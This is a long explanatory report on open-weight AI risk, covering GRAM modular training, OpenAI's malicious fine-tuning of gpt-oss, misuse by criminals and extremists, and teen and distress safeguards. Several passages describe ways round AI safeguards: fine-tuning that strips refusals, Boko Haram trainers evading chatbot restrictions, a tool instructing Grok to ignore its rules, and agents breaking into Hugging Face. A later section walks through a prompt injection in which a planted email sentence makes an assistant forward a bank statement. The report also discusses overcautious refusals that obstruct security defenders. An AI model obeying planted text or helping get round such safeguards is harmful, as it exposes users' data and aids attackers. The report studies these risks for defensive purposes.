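4. After training, the developer can switch off or delete the virology block. The rest of the model keeps working, but most of the virology is gone.

A developer could keep all the blocks in a closed model and switch on virology only for approved laboratories. For an open-weight release, it could delete the risky blocks before publishing, so users would have nothing to switch back on.

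The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject made up a tiny share of the training text. With different blocks switched on, the single model closely matched five separate models trained on filtered data, and it took a fifth of the compute to train. By contrast, fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning method MaxEnt.

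The team also tested both methods with half the text unlabelled, since any real training run would include some unlabelled text. It scored each model on a subject by how much ordinary training would have produced the same skill. A score of 1 matches a normal model, and lower is better on forbidden subjects, where GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. Filtering did worse because it treated unlabelled virology as general text, and the model learned from it. In GRAM, a block that has already specialised in virology seems to absorb much of the unlabelled virology too.

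Small models make most of their progress on any subject by learning how language works in general, which no filter removes, so a virology score of 0.60 can overstate how much virology a model knows. The gap between the removed and retained subjects widened as the team scaled the models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The durability test was far gentler than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects with about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM held up about as well as filtering under that test, but the researchers expect that a determined attacker with more data would recover part of the ability, as with filtered models. They also don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation between the blocks. Developers need an answer before they can rely on the method, because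 a model has to go through post-training to be useful as a product.

In a July post that Anthropic published during the dispute over Chinese models, Dario Amodei called modular training a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic is more cautious in its own account of the research, where it calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

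### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best where the dangerous knowledge is rare, precise and useless to most people. Much dangerous knowledge in biology is like this. It comes from a limited body of specialist papers, and a model that has never seen them can still write software, translate contracts and help with school biology. Filtering them out mainly hurts researchers, including some who work on vaccines, because making vaccines and making biological weapons draw on overlapping knowledge, as Roland and colleagues note.

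Amodei gives a reason to accept that loss. He worries that capable models could help people weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. If he is right, giving both sides such an ability at once would help attackers more, so keeping it out of open weights would protect people even though it slows some defenders.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to find it and understand how someone could exploit it. When Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find bugs in Firefox, it relied on the same skill an attacker would use to break in. A model that could not recognise an attack would be of little use to a hospital's security staff, who may be least able to pay for a specialist.

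It is also unclear what training data a developer would filter out to limit hacking ability, which seems to grow largely out of general skill at programming and at working through long tasks. When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training on hacking competitions, its results barely changed. Most of its failures were unrelated to security, such as managing its time badly, using tools incorrectly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. A model that gets better at ordinary software work will make fewer of these mistakes, so its hacking will improve even if it sees no new documents about hacking.

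A developer that wanted to remove the ability would therefore have to hold back coding as well, which is among the most valuable things these models do. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used coding as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking as an open problem. GRAM did separate cybersecurity papers from general code, but its developers measured how well the model predicted the text of those papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

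Early-access schemes such as Project Glasswing can't help with open weights, so a developer must either release the hacking ability to everyone or try to build a good programming model without it.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer still needs to know how dangerous a model would be without its built-in protections, and an ordinary safety test can't measure that. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained a private copy to cooperate and to do better at biology, the copy scored higher than OpenAI's 20% estimate for human experts.

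In worst-case testing, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, the developer assumes a capable attacker, does what that attacker would do to a private copy of the model, and tests the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it planned to release. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model of that class from scratch.

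The researchers first trained the copy to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without harming its general ability. They then trained one version to do well at biology with a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

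| Test | Against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | about level with Kimi K2 | one point better |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | slightly better than R1-0528 | worse |
| Long answers about biological threats | no clear difference | worse |
| Troubleshooting experiments that are not described online | clearly better | worse |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser | about the same |
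| Professional hacking challenges | not compared | worse |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | not compared | both failed every time |

OpenAI concluded from this that the model was below the "High" level even after hostile training, a judgement that *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) attributes to the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could already do in biology. The researchers had not given the Chinese models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

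Other limits, by contrast, may have led the study to underestimate the gains from training. The training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no newly discovered flaws in real software. The researchers never tried further pretraining on the filtered biology documents, which they said might produce larger gains. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to have a 75% chance of solving a professional hacking challenge. That many attempts would deter someone who wants to attack a live system without being noticed, but not someone searching published code for flaws on his own computer.

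#### How outsiders checked the work

Before release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: the evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. The changes included a cleaner version of a biology test that had overstated performance.

METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, reports that it could only propose changes OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and that OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for honest reasons and then publishes the new weights.

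#### How quickly the comparison aged

The study covered a single moment, and open-weight models have become far more capable since. DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo came out after gpt-oss. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without hints, four of which OpenAI rated easy. Within about a year, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete AISI's simulated network attack and GLM-5.3 could build full browser exploits. When the gpt-oss study appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Wallace and colleagues still wrote that the release had done limited net new harm, which is plausible because many stronger models followed.

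The same reasoning permits more dangerous models with every release. A developer that repeated the comparison in December 2026 would measure its model against much more capable rivals, and could publish something far more dangerous than gpt-oss while truthfully reporting a small marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Judging absolute risk requires a fixed threshold, and outsiders could not see OpenAI's. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High" and marked the request as urgent. OpenAI answered that it made such decisions through a holistic process, and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not tell METR what those thresholds were or how it had chosen them.

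## Who turns to open models when a product refuses

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing. Most people a chatbot refuses have neither, and many probably give up. Nobody has directly measured how many switch to an open-weight model, so the evidence comes from crime statistics, interviews with former fighters, and what AI companies disclose about their users.

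### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues sort the people who could misuse an open-weight model by their skill and resources. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Actor | What they can do with open weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model with ready-made software and use bypass tools that others have published | A man who sends scam messages from home |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on one machine with public tools | A programmer who sells hacking tools |
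| Professional teams | Retrain a model fully and build agents around it | A ransomware gang with its own engineers |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a model developer in expertise, data and computing | A state intelligence service |

This ranking describes ability, so it helps estimate q, the fraction of what people wanted that an open model still gives them. It is a poor guide to w, the share of blocked users who switch, because switching also depends on motivation. An intelligence service may keep using a closed product through false accounts because it is more convenient, while an ordinary user with an obsession may spend months learning to run a model at home.

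### A casual and a determined user

A casual user whom a chatbot refuses to help fake an invoice might try again the next day or forget about it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one in ten such users looks for an open-weight model, and those who do settle for a small one that runs on a laptop and does half the job. Then w is 0.1 and q is 0.5. In the same example, nine in ten determined users, who have a plan, time and some money, might switch, and a large rented model might serve them 90% as well as the product.

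| | w | q | Share of blocked misuse prevented (1 − w × q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 0.1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Determined user | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |

The same safeguard protects almost completely against casual users but only weakly against determined ones, so its overall effect depends on the mix of users and how much harm each kind does. Suppose a product blocks 1,000 people, of whom 990 are casual and 10 determined. If everyone would do the same amount of harm, the safeguard prevents 94% of it. If each determined user would do 100 times as much harm as a casual one, it prevents 57%, and at 1,000 times as much, 26%. People worried about spam and people worried about ransomware can therefore disagree about product safeguards while agreeing about how users behave.

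### One person can publish for everyone

An obvious objection is that casual users don't need any skill if a professional team has already stripped a model and published the result.

Published copies raise q for unskilled users. If q for the casual user rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and w stays at 0.1, the safeguard still prevents 91% of the blocked misuse. The loss is small because only one casual user in ten looks for another model. The objection is much stronger if an easy copy also leads people to switch who would otherwise have given up. If w rises to 0.4 and q is 0.9, the share prevented falls to 64%.

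The number of models stripped of safeguards matters less than how easy they are to find and use. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. A casual user still has to know that such models exist, choose one and install it.

A hosted service would remove those steps. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, imagines a frontier model stripped of its safeguards, hosted in a country with permissive laws and open to anyone with an account. The largest open models are too big for a home computer, but he points out that this protection ends once someone with enough hardware offers the service. Casual users could then reach the stripped model as easily as the product that had refused them.

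### Abuse images made with open models

People who use AI to make sexual abuse images of children provide the clearest evidence of a move to open models. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Developers released several open-source video models in 2025, and the analysts saw offenders start using them immediately.

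The charity counted about 15,000 AI-generated images and videos over the two years, 8,029 of them in 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. Nearly all of the 2024 total were still images. The number of still images fell by a third in 2025, to about 4,600. The drop fits the analysts' impression that some people who had been making still images moved to video once the models were available. But the charity does not record such moves, so the evidence for them is what its analysts say they have seen. Its totals also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports.

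Offenders also make and exchange their own versions of these models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark-web forum where 202 customised models were available in December 2025, some trained to produce likenesses of identified victims. The files are small and work offline, so removing them from a website does not stop people who already have copies from using them.

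These offenders have strong reasons to leave closed products. Mainstream services try to block such requests, and making the material is a crime in Britain, so a private computer is safer for them than an account a company can inspect. Making a picture also doesn't require a frontier model, and some offenders spend months mastering the tools. For this group, w and q are probably close to 1, and premise 3 is close to true.

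This is less true of people who come across the material with little effort. The charity found companion chatbots that produced criminal images alongside explicit conversations, and members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that some companies have launched image tools without adequate safeguards. A refusal from such a service would probably stop many people who had only clicked on an advertisement, even if it didn't stop someone who trains models at home.

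### Chatbots sold to criminals and extremists

Criminals have sold their own chatbots since at least July 2023, when the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In June 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two later tools with the same name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other sent its customers' requests to xAI's Grok with instructions meant to make Grok ignore its rules.

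In February 2026 Google's threat researchers reported a similar finding about Xanthorox, a hacking assistant. Its sellers advertised it as their own private model, but it relied on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. These sellers were free to build on open weights, and their customers would have valued the privacy. Some disguised a closed product instead, which suggests that they thought it was better or easier to run, and so that q was below 1 for their purposes.

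State hackers have also used both open and closed models. Google's *AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025, described malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. The malware got its commands from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models through Hugging Face, so the hackers did not need to run the model themselves. It also described an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it.

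Tech Against Terrorism found one chatbot made for extremists from a stripped open-weight model. A self-described National Socialist gave the model a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that refers to a neo-Nazi code, according to LBC. Hadley told LBC that he feared "a vulnerable teenager with a Nazi coach on call". Packaging like this could raise w, because buyers don't need to know about model weights. But apart from this chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, CBS News reported.

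### Misuse that stays on closed products

There is much more evidence of extremists using ordinary commercial chatbots. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, in 57 face-to-face sessions. The tools they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said both main factions had set up units to put commanders' questions to these systems and pass back the answers. The units had five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

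These products refused some requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but the former members described the refusals as manageable. Trainers linked to Islamic State supplied laptops and paid subscriptions and taught selected commanders how to get around restrictions. If a company blocked an account, the users switched to another. In the formula's terms, these were determined users for whom refusals were an inconvenience, and they kept using the products.

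Juelich's study doesn't establish how much AI improved the group's attacks, or whether the same tricks would work against newer safeguards. It is also somewhat out of date. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, though some training sessions they described were as late as 2025. Open-weight models were much weaker in 2024, so a fighter who already had a working ChatGPT account had little to gain from using an open model.

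In another case, an attacker also stayed with the product that had banned her. According to ASIS International, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account for breaking its rules, but she opened a second one and kept using the chatbot in the period before a shooting. For someone in that position, opening a new account is easier than switching to a new model, and the conversation continues much as before.

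These cases suggest that w is low partly because product safeguards are easy to get round. A company that made its safeguards harder to get round, for example by checking customers' identities, would stop more people, but more of them would then have a reason to try an open-weight model. Measuring w under today's safeguards may therefore underestimate how many people would switch if the safeguards were stricter.

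AI companies' reports also include a great deal of misuse by people who had not moved to open models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment from them. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the people behind them were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a group that had stolen customers' access keys to its OpenAI service and sold the access to others, who used it to make sexual images of celebrities. The group could have avoided the theft by downloading an open image model, so it presumably thought access to the closed service was worth the risk.

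These reports can't be used to estimate w, because a company sees only the people who use its own service. OpenAI can't see whether someone who leaves ChatGPT for a downloaded model goes on to commit fraud or loses interest. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open models study abuse of similar closed services to guess what people are doing with downloaded copies. This is sensible, but it works only to the extent that the same sorts of people use both.

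#### The biological research on Claude

According to *Čtvrtstoletí od 11. září znásobuje teroristickou hrozbu umělá inteligence* (2026), a Czech opinion piece in Lidovky.cz, people used Claude, a closed product, for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic stopped the research, and Dario Amodei acknowledged that safety measures were no longer keeping up with the technology.

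Capable open-weight models were available by then, but these people had not moved to one. They may have needed abilities that open models lacked, or had no reason to hide. Biologists who study a virus to make a vaccine ask many of the questions that a weapons maker would, so the research alone does not prove that anyone planned to make a weapon. The case does show that such research took place on a product where safeguards could apply. If the same users had moved to an open model after Anthropic stopped them, the value of the block would have depended on how much worse that model was at biology.

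### How far terrorists have adopted AI

Even setting aside open weights, researchers disagree about how much AI has changed terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with the practical side of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools, and the group links them to more than 70 deaths. In one of the better-known cases of 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier used ChatGPT before setting off a vehicle bomb in Las Vegas, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The German broadcaster DW cites an analysis in Militant Wire that found a notable rise in such cases during 2025.

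*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article in a journal of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that many feared uses remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

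Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but argues that it also applies to open-weight models. A model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is also cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company can watch it or switch it off, so he considers it close to an ideal technology for terrorists. This is a good argument about what they might choose in future, but Boko Haram had trainers and money and still chose subscriptions to commercial chatbots. Running a large model needs hardware that is hard to keep in a forest camp, while an account works on any connected laptop. Hadley adds that arrests lag months or years behind behaviour, so the lack of cases involving open models in late 2026 is only weak evidence of what people were doing then.

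*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only obstacle to an attack. An armed group also needs materials and organisation, and a group that depends on local people for recruits and supplies risks losing both if it kills indiscriminately. If these obstacles remain, an open model could answer every question as well as a closed one and still bring the user little closer to an attack. For mass-casualty weapons, q is therefore probably lower when measured by results than when measured by answers.

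#### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen with AI's help in hacking, biology or chemistry. It defines a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Stephen Casper explained some of the reasoning in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

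Casper expects the model involved to be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks closed developers who use every available protection can make their products very secure, but not perfectly secure, against consistent misuse. If he is right, determined people will look for the least protected model, which may be an open model or a careless company's chatbot. The formula counts only moves to open models as switching, so a low w would not mean that blocked users had given up.

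The prediction rules out less than it appears to, because it is hard to say in advance which closed models count as poorly safeguarded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. Juelich mentions this in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, and adds that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. She says no known case has yet reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. Casper thinks a major event will happen eventually and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two, but he declines to name a date.

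### What open models add to the harm

When people who have been refused turn to an open model and do harm with it, the model is only partly responsible, since they might have done some of that harm with a search engine. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose isolating the model's contribution by assessing marginal risk, which is the harm open models add to what people could do anyway.

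The method used by Kapoor and colleagues starts by naming a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails aimed at one company's staff. The analyst then works out how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences cope. The next steps are to gather evidence of what open models add, assess how hard it would be to defend against that added harm, and state the assumptions and remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies and found that most had not compared open models with existing tools, so the risk added by open models was unknown for most kinds of misuse. Sexual images made without a person's consent were an exception, since open image models had clearly made them easier to produce.

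To add this idea to the formula, let r be how well the next-best tool, such as a search engine or a laxer closed chatbot, would serve someone who looks elsewhere after a refusal. If the determined users in the earlier example had a tool with r = 0.6, and the same nine in ten looked for help, the blocked misuse would divide as follows.

| | Calculation | Share of blocked misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by the safeguard | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 19% |
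| Would happen anyway with other tools | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
| Added by the open model | 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.6) | 27% |

The safeguard fails to prevent 81% of this misuse, but open weights account for only 27 of those 81 percentage points. If search engines were as good as the open model, the open model would add nothing, and the safeguard would still prevent only 19%.

Tech Against Terrorism compared AI models with web search in its July 2026 pilot. For each request, the group ran the searches a competent person would try and graded how much the model added to the results. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what the searches found. Nine gave answers that he considers accurate and usable. This is evidence that r is below 1 for search engines. But 23 of the models were open-weight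 and four were closed, and the comparison was with the web, so the result does not show how much open models add to what people can already get from closed ones. The count of 15 also includes any model that gave a single such answer, which is a low bar.

The Government Accountability Office's finding is a problem for both sides of the argument. If four leading closed chatbots will produce attack plans, open models add less to the danger, but the closed products' safeguards also protect less than their makers claim.

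### Defenders switch too

Refusals also stop people with good intentions, some of whom turn to open models. Hugging Face turned to open models when closed models misclassified its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents as an attack.

A filter that sees only the request may be unable to tell investigating a break-in from preparing an attack, because investigators have to read the attacker's code, work out which flaw it used and check whether the flaw is still there. The attackers in this case were agents built by a closed developer, so the closed models' safeguards failed to prevent the break-in and then obstructed the people cleaning up after it.

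When a product mistakenly refuses a defender, the same formula, 1 − w × q, gives the share of useful help lost. Hugging Face resembles the determined user because it has skilled engineers and a large collection of models. With w and q both at 0.9, it would lose 19% of the help it wanted. A small hospital with one technician is more like the casual user, and with w at 0.1 and q at 0.5 it would lose 95%. Overcautious safeguards therefore do the most harm to defenders with the fewest alternatives, who often have the least money for specialists.

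Tse and colleagues list use by defenders among the benefits of open weights. Defenders can adapt a model to their own systems and run it on their own machines, which speeds up their response and makes them less dependent on a few companies. During a break-in, running the model locally also keeps details of the damaged systems from an outside provider.

### Whether open access favours attack or defence

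If both attackers and defenders switch to open models, the overall effect of open weights depends on who gains more. In July 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter that presented openness as essential to American technological leadership (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026). In a reply that Anthropic published, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

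His main example is biology, where he worries that attackers could move much faster than defenders. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to make and distribute enough vaccine for everybody.

The letter's claim is easier to defend for hacking. Hugging Face's investigators needed the same kind of skill as the intruder, and once they understood the break-in they could fix the vulnerability permanently. The benefit is smaller for organisations that can't install fixes quickly, and old equipment that nobody maintains may have no fix available.

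Both sides have commercial interests in the answer, and Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, according to Stokel-Walker. Amodei says he doesn't want to ban open-weight models and that tests before release should determine whether a model is dangerous.

Testing a model can only partly settle whether opening its weights reduces risk overall, because that also depends on the society that receives it. Tse and colleagues call this factor societal resilience, which includes the strength of a country's computer security and whether firms that make DNA check their orders. They argue that open weights reduce risk overall only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and attackers get hold of them. The same open-weight model could therefore be a net benefit in a country whose hospitals install security updates within days and a net danger in one where they take a year.

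## What product safeguards do besides stopping misuse

Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that once people have an open-weight model, the safeguards around closed ones are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about safeguards that stop people from doing things with a model, and he is close to right about determined users. But many product safeguards serve people who never try to misuse anything, and premise 4 doesn't account for them.

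### Who a safeguard protects, and from whom

| Kind of safeguard | Whom it protects | Against whom or what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User safety | The user | The product itself | A chatbot points a suicidal user to a crisis line |
| Security | The user and the operator | Outsiders | An email assistant can't send files to unknown addresses |
| Misuse prevention | Outsiders | The user | A filter blocks a request for fraudulent letters |

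Open weights defeat a safeguard when the person it restrains wants to avoid it and can run the model without it. This is true of safeguards against misuse, since a fraudster gains by switching to an unprotected copy. A company that doesn't want its assistant to leak its files has no reason to remove the protection, and it can add the same protection to a downloaded model. User safety is a mixed case, because a lonely or distressed person may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

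The formula 1 − w × q measures only blocked misuse, so a safeguard that scores zero on it could still be worth having for the other two purposes.

### Users in distress

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the billion weekly users claimed for ChatGPT by September 2026, that share would be 1.5 million people. These people need safeguards that help them, rather than ones that stop them from attacking others.

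OpenAI retrained its default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care. It also changed the software around the model by moving some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. It then measured how often answers did not meet its guidelines.

| | Fall in poor answers in real use | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, before and after |
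|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The size of the improvement depends a lot on who grades the answers. In the first row, the automated test results imply that failing answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while clinicians found only 39% fewer. Both figures can be right because the comparisons used different questions and different older models. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These figures are all based on grading answers and don't show whether fewer users came to harm.

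Some warning signs are recognizable only across several conversations. A person might write on Monday that life isn't worth living, and on Thursday ask a question that would seem harmless from anyone else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier conversations that a separate model writes and the company keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's internal tests spanning several conversations, safe answers improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. If those are relative gains, the 39% could mean that the share of safe answers rose from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to 97%.

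A model's trained responses to distress are part of its weights, so they would come with a download. Safety summaries require someone to store conversations and write notes, so an integrator that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model would have them only if it chose to do that work.

### Teenagers

Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to AI characters, said in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described questions about how the company would check users' ages.

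OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but changes how it behaves with them. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18, are automatically placed in a teen mode. In that mode ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

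The teen mode consists of settings, prompts and classifiers around the ordinary model, so it is almost purely a product safeguard. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT in the weeks before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterwards, more than 4,000 in all. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, includes results for 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged in advance to need a crisis response.

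| What ChatGPT's answer did | Before teen mode | After teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Hotline referrals fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%, and less for suicide and self-harm, from 88% to 77%. Reviewers thought much of the advice was clinically sound, and ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual roleplay before and after the launch. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused the differences.

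The alerts did worse. Testers opened more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer. Accounts registered as adult never moved into teen mode, even after the tester claimed to be 13. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026) gives part of OpenAI's reply, that the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, mostly on learning. That fairly describes most teenagers, but the alerts are meant for the teenagers it doesn't describe.

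Even working alerts would miss many families. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* points out, based on experience with social media, that most families don't benefit from parental controls because they don't understand or adopt them. These faults would exist even if nobody had ever published model weights, and OpenAI can repair them because it runs the product.

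Courts and state governments have started to press AI companies to fix their products. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has settled claims against it and that courts have refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. Section 230 is the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. As of early December, the claims in the eight state cases were still allegations. OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products under the threat of such claims.

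### Assistants hijacked by text they read

An assistant that handles email has to read messages from strangers. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words come from someone allowed to give it instructions. Attackers can exploit this, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

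1. A user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
2. One message contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, which tells it to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address.
3. The model treats the sentence as part of its task and calls the mail program.
4. The mail program sends the file, because the user gave the assistant permission to send mail.

The user did nothing wrong, and the attacker never needed an account with the AI company. There is no blocked user who might switch to another model, so premise 3 doesn't apply. An attacker with a powerful open-weight model could write a more convincing message, but the message would still have to get past the safeguards in the victim's product.

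Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which helps but doesn't always work. The operator can also limit what a hijacked assistant can do. For example, it can let the assistant write only to people in the user's address book, ask the user to confirm before a file leaves the company, or keep passwords where the assistant cannot read them. It can also have one model with no tools read the incoming mail and pass only a few fixed fields, such as the sender, the date and the amount due, to a second model that can act.

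Suppose attackers send a company 500 such messages. One model follows 1% of them and another follows 10% (both rates are invented), so the first is hijacked 5 times and the second 50 times. If the mail program sends only to addresses on the company's list, neither model can send the bank statement to the attacker. The hijacked assistant could still delete files or mislead its user, so the company would need other limits for those. The address rule works equally well whoever made the model, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds.

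Open weights make one part of this harder for defenders. If a company's assistant runs on a known open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model and test planted instructions privately until one works. With a closed model, the attacker has to practise on the service itself, where the operator might notice. On the other hand, as Tse and colleagues observe, a company that runs the model on its own machines can keep sensitive data on its premises, so one fewer outside party has access to it.

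### What an integrator must supply itself

A company that downloads a model has to supply for itself the protections that a closed service provides. Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on how to do this, announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security, the guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 more specific types.

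Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to confirm where a model came from before testing what it does. A valid cryptographic signature shows that the file is the one the developer published, according to Nvidia's documentation, but not that the developer trained the model well. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

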